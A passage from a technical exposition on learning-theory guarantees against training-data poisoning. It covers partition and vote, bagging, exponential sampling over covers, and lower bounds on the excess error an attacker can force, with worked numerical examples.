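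Gao and colleagues published an earlier version of partition and vote, inspired by work of Levine and Feizi. It covers budgets that shrink to a vanishing share of the data as n grows. As with the single random subset, their guarantee requires n/b to be at least the square of the number of examples the training method needs. For a method that needs 1,000 examples, that means a million examples per alteration. The analysis by Hanneke and colleagues lowers this to 7,000, because the vote tolerates a constant share of bad blocks.

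The earlier version handles an attacker who is stronger in one respect, because they can reorder the data as well as replace examples. Cutting blocks by position doesn't protect against this attacker, who can move the last example to the front, which shifts every boundary and changes every block. Gao and colleagues therefore assign examples to blocks using a hash function, which computes a block number from the example's content, with special treatment for repeated examples. A replacement can then change two blocks, the one the old example left and the one the new example joined. In the example with 700 blocks, 100 replacements could change 200 models, and an attack would need only 150 of the others to be wrong.

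Gao and colleagues also prove, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, that a learner cannot keep improving with more data and still resist an attacker who controls a fixed share of it. For any share β, however small, if a learner's error on clean realizable data falls far enough below β, there is a source on which an attacker who relabels a share β of the examples can force an error close to 1. In the proof, the inputs lie on two parallel circles on a sphere, one labelled 1 and the other 0. A slightly tilted boundary misclassifies only a short arc of each circle. The attacker relabels the arc around the test point and the matching arc on the other circle, so the sample looks like a clean sample labelled by the tilted rule. A learner that is accurate on every clean sample has to follow the tilted rule, and so gets the test point wrong. Partition and vote avoids this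 because its blocks stay small, which keeps its guaranteed clean error from falling far below η.

Each voter can be as small as a single training example. The K-nearest-neighbour rule takes the majority label of the K training inputs closest to x, so one replacement can change its margin by at most two votes. In tests on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues found that with K in the hundreds the rule kept an accuracy of around 80% when the attacker could replace 100 images for each test image. Its accuracy without an attack fell slightly as K grew. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network's input during training. Dropout improved accuracy on clean data but did not help against an attacker who added mislabelled copies of the test image. It leaves every example in the training set, and randomness protects a prediction only if it limits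 how much a few examples can influence the outcome.

### Bagging

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains a model on each of many random samples of the training data, called bags, and averages the models' predictions. The bags overlap, so each can contain half of the data or more. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with small blocks, but the guarantee is weaker.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, measure what happens when one training example is deleted at random. They call a learner (ε, δ)-stable if, for every data set and every test point, deleting an example moves the prediction by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the examples. For randomized learners, they also average over the learner's random choices. Like uniform stability, this condition must hold for every data set, but it averages over the examples,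 so a few of them may have a large influence.

Let p be the probability that a given example is in a bag. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the number of bags is unlimited, the bagged learner is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δε² ≥ (1/4n) · ( p/(1 − p) + q/(1 − p)² ).

The term q corrects for the dependence between examples in a bag of fixed size, where including one example makes another slightly less likely to be included. If each example joins the bag independently, q is 0. In general, the condition holds whenever δε² is at least p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)). With n = 500 and bags of half the data, this threshold is 1/1996, so at most about 25 of the 500 examples can move the prediction by more than 0.1 when deleted.

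The theorem holds for any training method, data source and number of features, even if an adversary chooses the test point, provided that the sampling treats all examples alike and the predictions are bounded. If a method predicts unbounded numbers, such as house prices, one can clip each model's prediction to the range of the training labels. The guarantee then holds relative to the width of that range, with 2/n added to δ.

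The theorem is easiest to understand when each example joins a bag independently with probability p. Deleting example i then changes the average prediction by the covariance between the bag's prediction and the presence of i in the bag, divided by 1 − p. A prediction between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so it can't correlate strongly with many independent events at once. The squares of the n changes therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)). For half-size bags this limit is 1/4 for any n, which allows 25 examples to change the average prediction by 0.1 each, or 2,500 to change it by 0.01 each. Soloff and colleagues also construct a training method whose bagged version fails the stability condition once δε² is about π times smaller than the guarantee requires, so the guarantee can't be improved much without further assumptions.

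A real learner can train on only a finite number of bags, B, which adds random error. For any δ′ above 0, the guarantee becomes (ε + √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)), δ + δ′). With 10,000 bags and δ′ = 0.05, this adds about 0.03 to ε and 0.05 to δ. Keeping the random error as small as the influence of a typical example requires on the order of n bags, which Soloff and colleagues call typically unrealistic.

They tested the theorem in simulations with 500 examples and 200 features. The features were independent normal variables, and the probability of label 1 followed a logistic formula with a coefficient of 0.1 on every feature. The training method was logistic regression with very weak regularization, which is unstable when the number of features is this close to the number of examples. They deleted each of the 500 examples in turn, retrained, and recorded how far the prediction moved at a new test point.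 They then did the same with a bagged model that used 10,000 bags of 250 examples. Deletions often moved the plain model's prediction far more than the bagged model's, and the bagged model stayed within the theorem's limit.

With 1,000 examples, plain logistic regression was already stable, and bagging made little difference. Deep regression trees were highly unstable but became stable with bagging. A small neural network exceeded the stability limit only slightly without bagging. The simulations did not measure how bagging affected accuracy.

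Bagging with half of the data in each bag protects well against losing or correcting a few records by accident, but poorly against an attacker. Soloff and colleagues prove that one example can move the bagged prediction by as much as p, the fraction of the data in each bag, which is 0.5 here. Their example is a method that memorizes its inputs and answers 1 exactly when the test point is in its training data. The nearest-neighbour rule is also vulnerable, because one mislabelled copy of the test point makes the prediction wrong in every bag that contains it. A second copy raises the share of wrong bags from one half to three quarters.

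An attacker can pick the most influential examples, so protecting against attacks requires small bags. With bags of 143 examples out of 100,000 and 100 alterations, about 13% of bags contain an altered example, close to the 14% of blocks an attacker can affect under partition and vote. Elisseeff and colleagues showed that bags of about √n examples reduce the average change from one deletion to order 1/√n, and the newer theorem reaches that order with half of the data in every bag. For n = 10,000, that allows bags of 5,000 examples instead of 100, which can make a large difference to accuracy.

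### The cut-off at one half

A classifier must turn the average of the models into a label. Outputting 1 whenever the average is above one half brings back the jump that averaging removed, because the label flips if deleting one example moves the average from 0.501 to 0.499. Comparing the average with a common random threshold, as in the previous section, avoids the jump.

Partition and vote also ends in a hard cut-off, and on noisy labels it can be worse than a plain majority vote. Suppose an attacker can alter 100 of 100,000 fair coin tosses. The number of ones has a standard deviation of 158, so he can control a plain majority vote in about 47% of samples. If the tosses are instead split into 700 blocks and each block votes for its majority, the side he opposes leads by a single toss in about 47 blocks, and he can reverse each of these with one alteration. With his remaining alterations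 he can reverse about 27 more blocks, using two alterations each. He can therefore reverse over 70 blocks, while the number of blocks voting for 1 has a standard deviation of only 13, so he can control the result in practically every sample.

This doesn't contradict the bound of 6e, because each model's error e is about one half when predicting a fair coin flip, so the bound is above 1. In general, e is rarely below the error of the best rule in the class, so the guarantee is of little use once that rule errs on more than a few percent of inputs. Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee for agnostic data uses the same algorithm with a different training method and has the same limitation. With noisy labels, the learner has to randomize its answer.

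### Why random subsets miss the best rate on noisy data

Training on one random subset randomizes the answer and is nearly optimal on the coin problem, but for general classes and agnostic data its guarantee is weaker than the best achievable. A good training method with k examples has an excess error of about √(d/k), and a random subset of size k contains an altered example with probability up to about kη. The sum of the two is smallest, of order (dη)^(1/3), when k is near (d/η²)^(1/3). The best achievable excess error under attack is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1 and η = 0.001, leaving out constants, the subset method trains on 100 examples and guarantees an excess error of about 10%, while the best achievable is about 3%.

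Dagan and Feldman find a similar gap for uniform stability. To reach uniform stability γ and excess error α on agnostic data, subset training needs order d/(γα²) examples, while their algorithm needs about d/(γα) + d/α², up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, subset training needs 400,000 examples and their algorithm needs 24,000.

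The subset method's guarantee is weaker because it must assume that changing one example in the subset can change the answer. This assumption is far too pessimistic for the coin vote in the previous section, but Chornomaz and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether any natural training method is as resilient for general classes.

Some accurate methods lack this stability. For example, the best available method for a class can be given a lookup table that returns the stored label for any input in its training data. If exact repeats are rare, as they are with continuous measurements, the table almost never affects the error on clean data. But once an attacker inserts mislabelled copies of x, every model trained on a subset containing one of them mislabels x. A guarantee that covers every training method must cover this one too, so reaching √(dη) requires a learner whose choice of rule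 no single example can influence much.

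## Choosing a rule at random, weighted by its training error

Exponential sampling uses every example and keeps predictions stable by limiting how much each one counts, whereas training on a random subset does so by withholding most examples from the learner. The learner computes the training error of every rule in the class, then draws a rule at random, giving much higher probability to rules that make few errors. McSherry and Talwar introduced this method in differential privacy in 2007 as the exponential mechanism. Chornomaz and colleagues use it to reach the √(dη) rate on noisy data.

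### A finite list of rules

Suppose the class has m rules, and let L(h) be the training error of rule h, the share of the n training examples that it gets wrong. The learner picks h with probability

Pr(h) = e^(−tL(h)) / W,

where W is the sum of e^(−tL(h)) over all m rules. The number t controls how strongly the learner favors accurate rules. At t = 0 it picks uniformly, and as t grows it behaves more and more like a learner that always returns the rule with the fewest training errors.

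Suppose a learner chooses among 100 cut-offs for a blood test, with n = 100,000 and t = 215. A rule with 2,000 more training errors than the best one has a weight 74 times smaller, so the learner rarely picks it. A rule with only 10 more errors has a weight 2% smaller, so the learner picks it almost as often as the best. Altering 10 examples can change the gap between two rules by at most 20 errors, because each alteration can add an error to one rule and remove one from the other. This changes the ratio of their weights by at most 4.4%. The same alterations could make a learner that always returns the rule with the fewest errors switch from one rule to the other.

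To derive the accuracy bound, let L* be the lowest training error of any rule on the list, and let E be the average over the learner's random choice of h.

1. E e^(tL(h)) = m/W, because the factor e^(tL(h)) cancels the weight of each of the m rules.
2. W is at least e^(−tL*), the weight of the best rule, so E e^(tL(h)) ≤ m e^(tL*).
3. The exponential function is convex, so e^(t E L(h)) ≤ E e^(tL(h)) by Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms gives E L(h) ≤ L* + (ln m)/t.

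With m = 100 and t = 215, the average training error is at most 0.021 above the best. Bad draws are also rare. Each rule whose training error exceeds the best by a or more has at most e^(−ta) times the best rule's weight, so the probability of drawing any such rule is at most m e^(−ta). *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) states this as a bound on the excess error, which stays below (ln(m/β))/t with probability at least 1 − β. Here, the excess is at most 0.043 in 99% of draws.

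Changing a share η of the examples changes the training error of every rule by at most η, so each weight, and the sum W of the weights, changes by a factor of at most e^(tη). The probability of each rule therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη) in either direction. Chornomaz and colleagues add up these changes over all the rules to get the stability bound λ ≤ 4tη for the learner that applies the common threshold from earlier.

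Grouping the rules by their answers gives a bound eight times smaller. For a test point x, the odds of answering 1 are the total weight of the rules that answer 1 at x divided by the total weight of the rules that answer 0. Each total changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), so the odds change by a factor of at most e^(2tη). Multiplying the odds by e^a moves a probability by at most a/4, which gives λ ≤ tη/2. On the coin problem an attacker comes very close to this limit, so the bound can hardly be improved.

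### Choosing t

A larger t makes the learner more accurate and less stable. The table shows both effects for m = 100 and η = 0.0001.

| t | Average training error above the best, at most | Published bound on λ, 4tη | Bound from the odds, tη/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 215 | 0.021 | 0.086 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 0.009 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.100 |

Chornomaz and colleagues set t = √((ln m)/η), which makes (ln m)/t and tη both equal to √(η ln m). In this example t is about 215, and their bound on λ is 0.086. Their bound on the clean excess error is √(η ln m) + 4√((ln 2m)/n), which for n = 100,000 comes to 0.021 + 0.029, or about 0.05. The second term allows for a rule's training error being lower than its true error. A standard inequality for the largest of m such gaps reduces this term to √((ln m)/(2n)), about 0.005. With the sharper form of both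 bounds, the excess error under attack is at most 0.037, compared with 0.14 from the published bounds.

Like the size of the coin vote, the best t depends on the attacker's share η and not on n. The learner has to set t from a guess at η, but a wrong guess has a limited effect because the bound on λ grows only in proportion to the true share. If the attacker controls four times the expected share, the bound is four times larger. The length of the list matters little, since going from 100 rules to 10,000 doubles ln m and raises both bounds by a factor of 1.4.

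For the coin problem the list has two rules, "always 1" and "always 0". With η = 0.01, t is 8.3. On a balanced sample of 10,000 tosses, an attacker who replaces 100 of them moves the probability of answering 1 from 0.50 to 0.54, and the clean excess error on the worst coin is 0.033. The vote on 21 random tosses had almost the same figures, a shift of 0.04 and an excess error of 0.037. The resemblance is expected, because Chornomaz and colleagues arrived at exponential sampling by asking how often a vote on a random subset picks each rule. They found that the probability falls roughly exponentially with the square of the rule's error. Exponential sampling uses the error itself instead of its square, and it works for any finite list, including lists where a majority vote over tosses has no natural counterpart.

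A learner that must return a rule from the class can return the rule it drew instead of using the common threshold. If its coins are private, this doesn't change its error under attack.

### Covers for infinite classes

The class of all thresholds on the real line is infinite, so ln m is infinite and the bounds above give no guarantee. But most of these rules nearly agree with many others, so the learner can use a short list of representatives. Such a list is a cover if every rule in the class nearly agrees with some rule on the list.

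To build a finite set of rules to choose from, the learner takes k of its training inputs, groups together all rules that label those inputs identically, and keeps one rule from each group. For thresholds, 50 distinct inputs cut the line into 51 intervals, and thresholds in the same interval label all 50 inputs alike, so 51 thresholds are enough. For a class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of groups to (ek/d)^d when k is larger than d + 1. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the limit is about 10^24, compared with about 10^301 possible labellings of 1,000 points. The bounds on error and stability depend on the number of groups only through its natural logarithm, which is at most about 55 in this example.

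The representatives are close to the rules they stand for because two rules that disagree on many inputs will probably disagree somewhere in a large random sample. If two rules disagree on 5% of all inputs, the probability that 1,000 random inputs contain none of those 5% is 0.95^1000, or about 10^(−22). The full proof has to rule out this coincidence for every pair of rules at once, which is possible because the number of labellings is limited. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, on average over the k inputs, every rule in the class disagrees with its nearest representative on at most (13d/k) ln(2ek/d) of the inputs. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, using the cover lowers accuracy by at most about d/k.

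This is much better than the √(d/k) that a learner gets when it trains on only k examples. Deciding which of two rules is more accurate on noisy labels takes about 1/ε² examples if their errors differ by ε, but detecting that two rules differ on a share ε of the inputs takes only about 1/ε. The small subsample is enough to detect such differences, and the learner ranks the rules by running exponential sampling on the much larger sample.

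### Why the subsample must miss the altered examples

Exponential sampling limits how much a rule's probability can change if the rule is on the list both before and after the alteration. But if an attacker changes one of the k inputs behind the cover, the list itself can change, and a rule's probability can drop from 0.3 to 0. Because the representatives are chosen arbitrarily, changing a single input could even replace the whole list. The proofs therefore use the worst case whenever the subsample contains an altered example, which is rare because the subsample is small and chosen at random.

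A random subsample of k examples contains an altered one with probability at most kη, and using the cover adds about d/k to the error. The sum kη + d/k is smallest when k is about √(d/η), where it equals 2√(dη). Training on a random subset gave only the weaker bound (dη)^(1/3). Sampling from the m rules in the cover with exponential weights adds a multiple of √(η ln m). Since ln m is at most d ln(ek/d), this term is also of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor.

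Dagan and Feldman and Chornomaz and colleagues both follow this plan but make different choices, because they protect against different changes.

| | Dagan and Feldman | Chornomaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the data | one example | a share η of all examples |
| Subsample for the cover | about γn examples from the whole sample | √(d/4η) examples from the first half |
| Data for exponential sampling | the whole sample | the second half |
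| t | γn/2 | √((ln m)/η) |

When only one example changes, a random subsample of γn examples contains it with probability γ, so the subsample can grow with n and the cover becomes finer. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the examples alters more of them as n grows, so the subsample has to stay the same size. Chornomaz and colleagues use separate halves of the data to build the list and to score it. This makes the scoring data independent of the list, so they can apply their theorem for finite lists directly. The split can double the chance that the subsample contains an altered example, since the attacker can put every alteration in the first half. Their proof has kη where it should have 2kη, but the final constant is large enough to absorb the difference.

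The cover depends only on inputs, not labels, so the learner can avoid the problem in two ways. If the attacker can change labels but not inputs, the learner can build the cover from all its inputs, and only the exponential sampling contributes to λ. If the learner has unlabelled inputs from the same source that nobody could have altered, it can build the cover from those. *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (2024) makes the corresponding assumption for privacy, treating some unlabelled data as public and protecting only the rest.

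### Lists that depend on the whole sample

A recent variant lets the list change with the data and needs no hidden subsample. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) explains it with rules that answer 1 exactly on the inputs in a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The candidates are the subspaces spanned by sets of positive examples. Removing one example eliminates every candidate that cannot be spanned without it.

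For each such V there is a smaller subspace W, spanned by the other examples in V, that contains the same examples except u. The learner adds a bonus for each dimension a subspace lacks, large enough to make V's probability at most δ/8 times W's, where δ is a tiny number fixed in advance. Each W corresponds to at most one V, so the learner picks a candidate that could disappear with probability at most δ/8.

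Moran and Yan construct a similar bonus for every class of finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of richness than the VC dimension. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so this variant does not cover them, and the hidden subsample is still necessary for them. The variant also keeps the whole rule stable, which is more than stable predictions require.

### What the two theorems guarantee

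Dagan and Feldman prove that for every class of VC dimension d there is a γ-uniformly stable learner with excess error at most α, on any data source, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, from

n = O( d ln(1/α)/(γα) + (d + ln(1/β))/α² )

examples. The first term appears twice in the proof. The cover needs a subsample of about d/α examples, and that subsample may be only a share γ of the data, so n has to be about d/(γα). Exponential sampling with t = γn/2 loses 2(ln m)/(γn) in accuracy, and keeping that below α takes about as many examples. The second term is what any learner needs, stable or not, for its training errors to reflect the true errors to within α.

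The stability bound is the sum of two terms. The changed example lies in the subsample with probability at most γ. Otherwise the list is the same for both samples, and exponential sampling changes the probability of any answer by at most 2γ. The learner is therefore 3γ-stable, and replacing γ with γ/3 makes it γ-stable while changing only the constant. Dagan and Feldman also show how to shorten the list to just enough rules that every rule agrees with one of them on all but a fraction α of the subsample. The shortened list has about (1/α)^O(d) rules, so the logarithm becomes ln(1/α).

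They describe stability at γ = α as requiring essentially no extra data. But with d = 10 and α = γ = 0.05, each term is 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so stability doubles the amount of data. They also prove a lower bound that matches their theorem up to logarithmic factors.

Chornomaz and colleagues bound the effect of targeted alteration directly. For every class of VC dimension d, every budget η below 1/(4d) and every n of at least 1/η, their learner has

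excess error under attack ≤ 36 √(dη) ln(e/(dη))

on every data source. Of the constant 36, the clean excess error accounts for 32 and λ for 4. The guarantee holds for a learner with private coins, and the common threshold extends it to public ones.

### From one changed example to many

The theorem of Dagan and Feldman already implies this rate. Their learner needs about d/(γα) + d/α² examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Suppose n is larger than d/α², so that the second term is satisfied. The learner can then have uniform stability γ of about d/(αn). An attacker who alters ηn examples can move the probability of any answer by at most

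ηn × γ = ηn × d/(αn) = dη/α.

The sample size cancels because, with more data, each example counts for less but the attacker controls proportionally more of them. The excess error under attack is at most α + dη/α. This bound is smallest at α = √(dη), where it equals 2√(dη). At that α, the requirement n ≥ d/α² becomes n ≥ 1/η, the same condition as in the later theorem.

For example, let d = 10, η = 0.00001 and n = 1,000,000, so the attacker alters 10 examples. Then α is 0.01 and γ is 0.001. Ten alterations move a probability by at most 0.01, and the excess error under attack is at most 0.02, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With the logarithm included, the bound is of order √(dη ln(1/(dη))), which is slightly better than the bound in the 2025 theorem because the logarithm is under the square root.

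So the upper bound could have been proved in 2020, two years before Hanneke and colleagues asked whether random choices could help on noisy data. Dagan and Feldman mention that stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning but do not pursue the idea. Chornomaz and colleagues credit them, among others, with the technique of sampling from a cover built on a subsample. The 2025 paper adds an explicit constant, a treatment of public coins and a proof that the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

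### What the constants leave

The explicit constant in the published bound is so large that the bound falls below 1 only when dη is less than about four in a million. Random guessing is wrong half the time, so a useful bound must be below one half, which requires dη to be less than about nine in ten million. For a class with d = 10 and an attacker who alters a single example, that means more than 11 million training examples. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 5% requires dη to be about five in a billion.

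The learner itself can do much better than its guarantee. Take thresholds on a continuous measurement, with n = 100,000 and η = 0.0001. The published bound is 3.7, which is worthless. A direct count for the same learner goes as follows:

- The subsample has 50 examples from the first half, so the list has 51 thresholds and t is 198.
- Each altered example in the first half has a chance of at most 50/50,000 = 0.001 of entering the subsample.
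- Each altered example in the second half moves a prediction by at most t/(2 × 50,000) = 0.002.
- The best strategy for the attacker is therefore to put all 10 alterations in the second half, so λ is at most 0.02.
- Exponential sampling loses (ln 51)/198 = 0.02 in accuracy, and the second half of the data misleads the learner by at most 0.006.
- The best threshold lies in an interval that contains, on average, at most 2/51 = 0.04 of the inputs, so the cover loses at most that much.

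The excess error under attack is therefore at most about 0.09, roughly a fortieth of the theorem's bound. Most of the difference comes from the constant 13 in the general bound for covers. For a particular class, it is better to count labellings and interval sizes directly than to rely on the theorem.

Such counts do not help when dη is large. The theorem assumes η < 1/(4d), so it does not apply to a linear classifier on 10,000 features, which has d = 10,001, when the budget is one example in 10,000.

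### The cost of listing every rule

The learner has to find a representative for each labelling of the subsample and compute its training error. This is trivial for thresholds, and for a class with d = 2 and η = 0.000002 the subsample has 500 inputs and the list has at most about 460,000 rules. For linear classifiers on ten features, with η = 0.000001, the subsample has 1,658 inputs and the list could have up to about 5 × 10^28 rules. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) builds the same kind of cover to make predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in many overlapping groups, and gives a running time that is exponential in d. Exponential sampling over a cover proves that stable learning is possible with a given amount of data, but it is a practical training method only for very simple classes.

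The learner can draw a rule without computing W by adding independent Gumbel noise to each rule's score, −tL(h), and picking the rule with the highest total. This gives exactly the right probabilities. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a method for releasing private data, speeds up the draw with a result showing that about √m noise draws are enough if the learner already knows the √m highest scores. Finding these quickly requires scores with a special structure. Even then, a list of 5 × 10^28 rules would need about 2 × 10^14 draws.

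A more promising idea is to put the noise on the examples instead of the rules, and then train once. The learner never has to list the rules. It only needs a routine that returns the rule with the lowest training error, which standard training software does approximately. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, give each past example an extra random weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and call such a routine once per prediction. They prove that the predictions, averaged over the noise, are close to those of exponential weighting over a cover, and the cover is used only in the proof. In their setting, examples arrive one at a time, possibly from a source that reacts to the learner, and the distribution of each input can't be too concentrated. The goal is to keep the total number of errors low.

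Their noise is too small to stop a targeted attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. On the coin problem with 10,000 tosses, their learner answers 1 when the ones outnumber the zeros by more than a random amount with standard deviation 100. On a balanced sample it answers 1 with probability 0.50. An attacker who turns 100 zeros into ones gives the ones a lead of 200 and raises that probability to 0.98. With ten times as much noise, the probability would rise only to 0.58, the same as for the vote on 101 random tosses. Their theorem does not cover that much noise or targeted alteration, so the coin result cannot be extended to richer classes.

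*Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes* (Block and Shetty, 2025) comes closer to an efficient version. Its learner adds normally distributed noise on a set of auxiliary inputs and makes one call to the error-minimizing routine. The learner is differentially private, so each training example has a limited effect on the probability of choosing any given rule. The proof requires the class to be well separated, meaning that any two rules disagree on at least a share of order ρ² of some reference distribution over inputs. The noise then affects any two rules differently enough that one example seldom decides which of them is chosen.

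The earlier calculation, which extended the bound from one changed example to many, also works here. For privacy level ε, the learner needs about d/(αερ²) examples, plus the usual d/α². An attacker who can change a fraction η of the examples can therefore move a prediction by about ηnε = dη/(αρ²). The best choice of α gives an excess error under attack of order √(dη)/ρ, ignoring logarithms. For the class of all labellings of 50 points, ρ is about 1/√50, so this is about seven times the optimal rate, but the learner avoids listing 2^50 (about 10^15) rules. The condition excludes thresholds on the real line, since two thresholds can be arbitrarily close together.

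The obstacle is smaller for untargeted corruption because the learner does not need to keep each prediction stable. Blanc gives an efficient learner for malicious noise that also relies on an error-minimizing routine. It uses O(d/ε²) examples to come within ε of the optimal error.

All these methods assume that an error-minimizing routine is available. Block and Shetty note that learning is computationally intractable in the worst case even for halfspaces, the linear classifiers used in the earlier examples. Their privacy proof also assumes that the routine finds an exact minimizer, which ordinary neural network training does not guarantee.

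## What stability costs in accuracy and data

On noisy data, exponential sampling over a cover has excess error of order √(dη) under attack, up to a logarithmic factor. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant and the logarithmic factor. Chornomaz and colleagues prove this limit by starting with a single coin, where the excess error remains however many tosses the learner sees.

### One coin

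Let F(p) be the probability that a learner answers 1 after training on n untouched tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. Let η = 0.01, and consider coins with p between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 1/2 ± √η. At p = 0.6, answering 1 is wrong 40% of the time and answering 0 is wrong 60% of the time, so the learner's clean excess error is 0.02 if F(0.6) = 0.9 and 0.1 if F(0.6) = 0.5. To be accurate at both p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the learner needs F(0.4) near 0 and F(0.6) near 1.

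Suppose F rises by 0.8 over this range, from 0.1 to 0.9. If we divide the range into ten steps of width 0.02, F must rise by at least 0.08 on one of them, say from 0.51 to 0.53. The attacker chooses the coin in the middle of that step, with p = 0.52. When the test toss is a 1, he alters the sample to look like tosses of the 0.51 coin, and when it is a 0, like tosses of the 0.53 coin. Either change takes about 1% of the tosses. The learner's probability of answering 1 is then at least 0.08 lower when the answer should be 1 than when it should be 0, and the excess error is at least half of that, 0.04.

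For general η, the range has 1/√η steps of width 2η, so F rises by order √η on at least one of them. The argument does not depend on the number of tosses. More data lets a learner make F steeper, but that only increases the largest rise over a single step.

A learner can also make F flatter, so that no step is large, but it then loses accuracy on the end coins. A fixed list of nine coins shows that it must incur at least one of the two losses. Seven of the coins have p = 0.44, 0.46, ..., 0.56, and the attacker shifts each by 0.01 as before. The attacker does not shift the other two, which have p = 0.43 and p = 0.57. R denotes the increase in F from p = 0.43 to p = 0.57.

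- On each of the seven coins, the excess error is at least half the rise of F over the step around that coin. The seven steps join end to end, so the average is at least R/14, or 0.071R.
- On the two end coins, the average excess error is 0.07(1 − R).

If the attacker picks one of the two groups with equal probability, and then a coin at random within it, the average excess error is at least 0.035 for every R, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the learner. Chornomaz and colleagues use a list with different numbers and prove a lower bound of √η/16 for every η.

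The number of tosses an attacker must alter to shift the coin's apparent probability of heads varies from sample to sample. With 10,000 tosses, a shift of 0.01 takes 100 alterations on average and more than 130 in fewer than one sample in 500. So for every learner, there is a coin on which an attacker who can alter 1.3% of the tosses forces an excess error of at least about 0.033. The best vote on random tosses guarantees an excess error of at most about 0.084 against the same attacker, within a factor of three of this lower bound.

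### Many coins

The coin example extends to d equally common inputs, each with its own coin. A class of VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so on those inputs it contains the best rule for any combination of biases. An attacker who knows which input the learner will face can use all his alterations on examples with that input. With d = 10, η = 0.001 and n = 100,000, he can alter 100 examples, and that input appears about 10,000 times, so he controls about 1% of its tosses. In general he controls a share dη of the tosses for that input, and the floor for one coin becomes √(dη).

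This reasoning has a gap because the learner also sees the tosses of the other coins. Suppose the attacker gives all ten coins the same bias of 0.52. A learner that pools the 100,000 tosses finds about 52% ones, give or take 0.16 points, and the attacker's 100 alterations can move that share by only 0.1 points. The learner therefore correctly answers 1 for every coin. Any other fixed relationship between the biases could help a learner in the same way.

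Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each bias independently at random from a list like the one above. The tosses of nine coins then carry no information about the tenth, so the learner faces ten separate one-coin problems. The list must be bad for every learner at once. A bias tailored to one learner would not be enough, because a learner's behaviour on one coin may depend on the tosses of all the others. The proof uses the random draw only to show that a single bad data source exists. If the excess error is above the floor on average over all combinations of biases, it is above the floor for at least one of them.

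The final theorem holds for every class of VC dimension d, every budget η below 1/d, and every learner, randomized or deterministic. Once n is at least (6/η) ln(64/√(dη)), there is a data distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of at least √(dη)/36 without seeing the learner's random bits. With smaller samples, the shortage of data alone causes about as much excess error, up to a logarithmic factor.

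### One source at many sample sizes

The bad source in this theorem may change with the sample size, so the loss could still disappear as we collect more data from a single source. Without an attacker, it does disappear. For example, a majority vote on a coin with p = 0.52 is practically always right after 100,000 tosses.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, with an attacker, every learner has one fixed source on which its excess error is at least of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. The list of biases does not depend on n, so the number of possible sources is finite. With nine biases on the list, there are nine sources for d = 1 and about 3.5 billion for d = 10. At every large sample size, at least one of these sources gives the learner an excess error of at least this order. Since there are finitely many sources and infinitely many sample sizes, some source must do so infinitely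 often.

The learner may do well on that source at other sample sizes, but its bad sizes cannot be rare on every source. At each large n, the excess error averaged over the list is above the floor. So for some source on the list, the excess error averaged over all sizes up to N is at about the floor or above it for infinitely many N.

### Data without label noise

When some rule in the class makes no errors, the extra error from requiring stability falls to order dη, which partition and vote achieves. Hanneke and colleagues prove that it cannot fall further. Their proof uses a data source with one very common input and d − 1 rare ones, each with probability η/2. Fair coin tosses fix the label of every input before the learner sees any data.

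A rare input appears ηn/2 times in the sample on average, so in at least half of all samples it appears no more than ηn times. The attacker can then relabel every example that contains it. The sample looks the same whichever label is true, so the learner does no better than a coin toss on that input. For example, suppose an attacker can alter 100 of a lender's 100,000 records. If a certain type of applicant makes up 0.05% of the records, the attacker can alter all of the roughly 50 records of that type.

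Hanneke and colleagues obtain a lower bound of dη/32, capped at 1%, for any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. In large samples, each rare input can have a probability close to η and still fall within the budget, which raises the lower bound to about (d − 1)η/2. For linear classifiers on ten features (d = 11) and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.5%, while the best guarantee for partition and vote, 16dη, is 18%. They list closing this gap in the constants as an open problem.

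Stability requires more data or a greater loss of accuracy when labels are noisy, because an attacker can then change predictions on common inputs. The labels for a common input may be almost evenly split, so altering a few examples is enough to change the answer. Without noise, the attacker succeeds only on inputs where he can alter nearly all the relevant examples.

### Stability on every sample

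Uniform stability has a price of its own, which the learner pays in data. Dagan and Feldman prove that any γ-uniformly stable learner with an average error of at most α on every realizable source needs

n ≥ (d − 1)/(8γα)

examples, for α up to 1/4. Take d = 11, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.001, where the formula gives 25,000. The hard source has ten rare inputs, each with probability 0.02 and a label that a fair coin decided beforehand. With 25,000 examples, each rare input appears about 500 times. If its label had been the other one, those 500 examples would have been different, and everything else would have been the same. Uniform stability lets 500 changes move a probability by at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. The learner would need to move it from 0 to 1 to be right in both cases, so it errs at least 25% of the time on average. The rare inputs make up 20% of the data, and 25% of 20% is exactly the permitted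 5%. With fewer examples, the learner errs more often than that.

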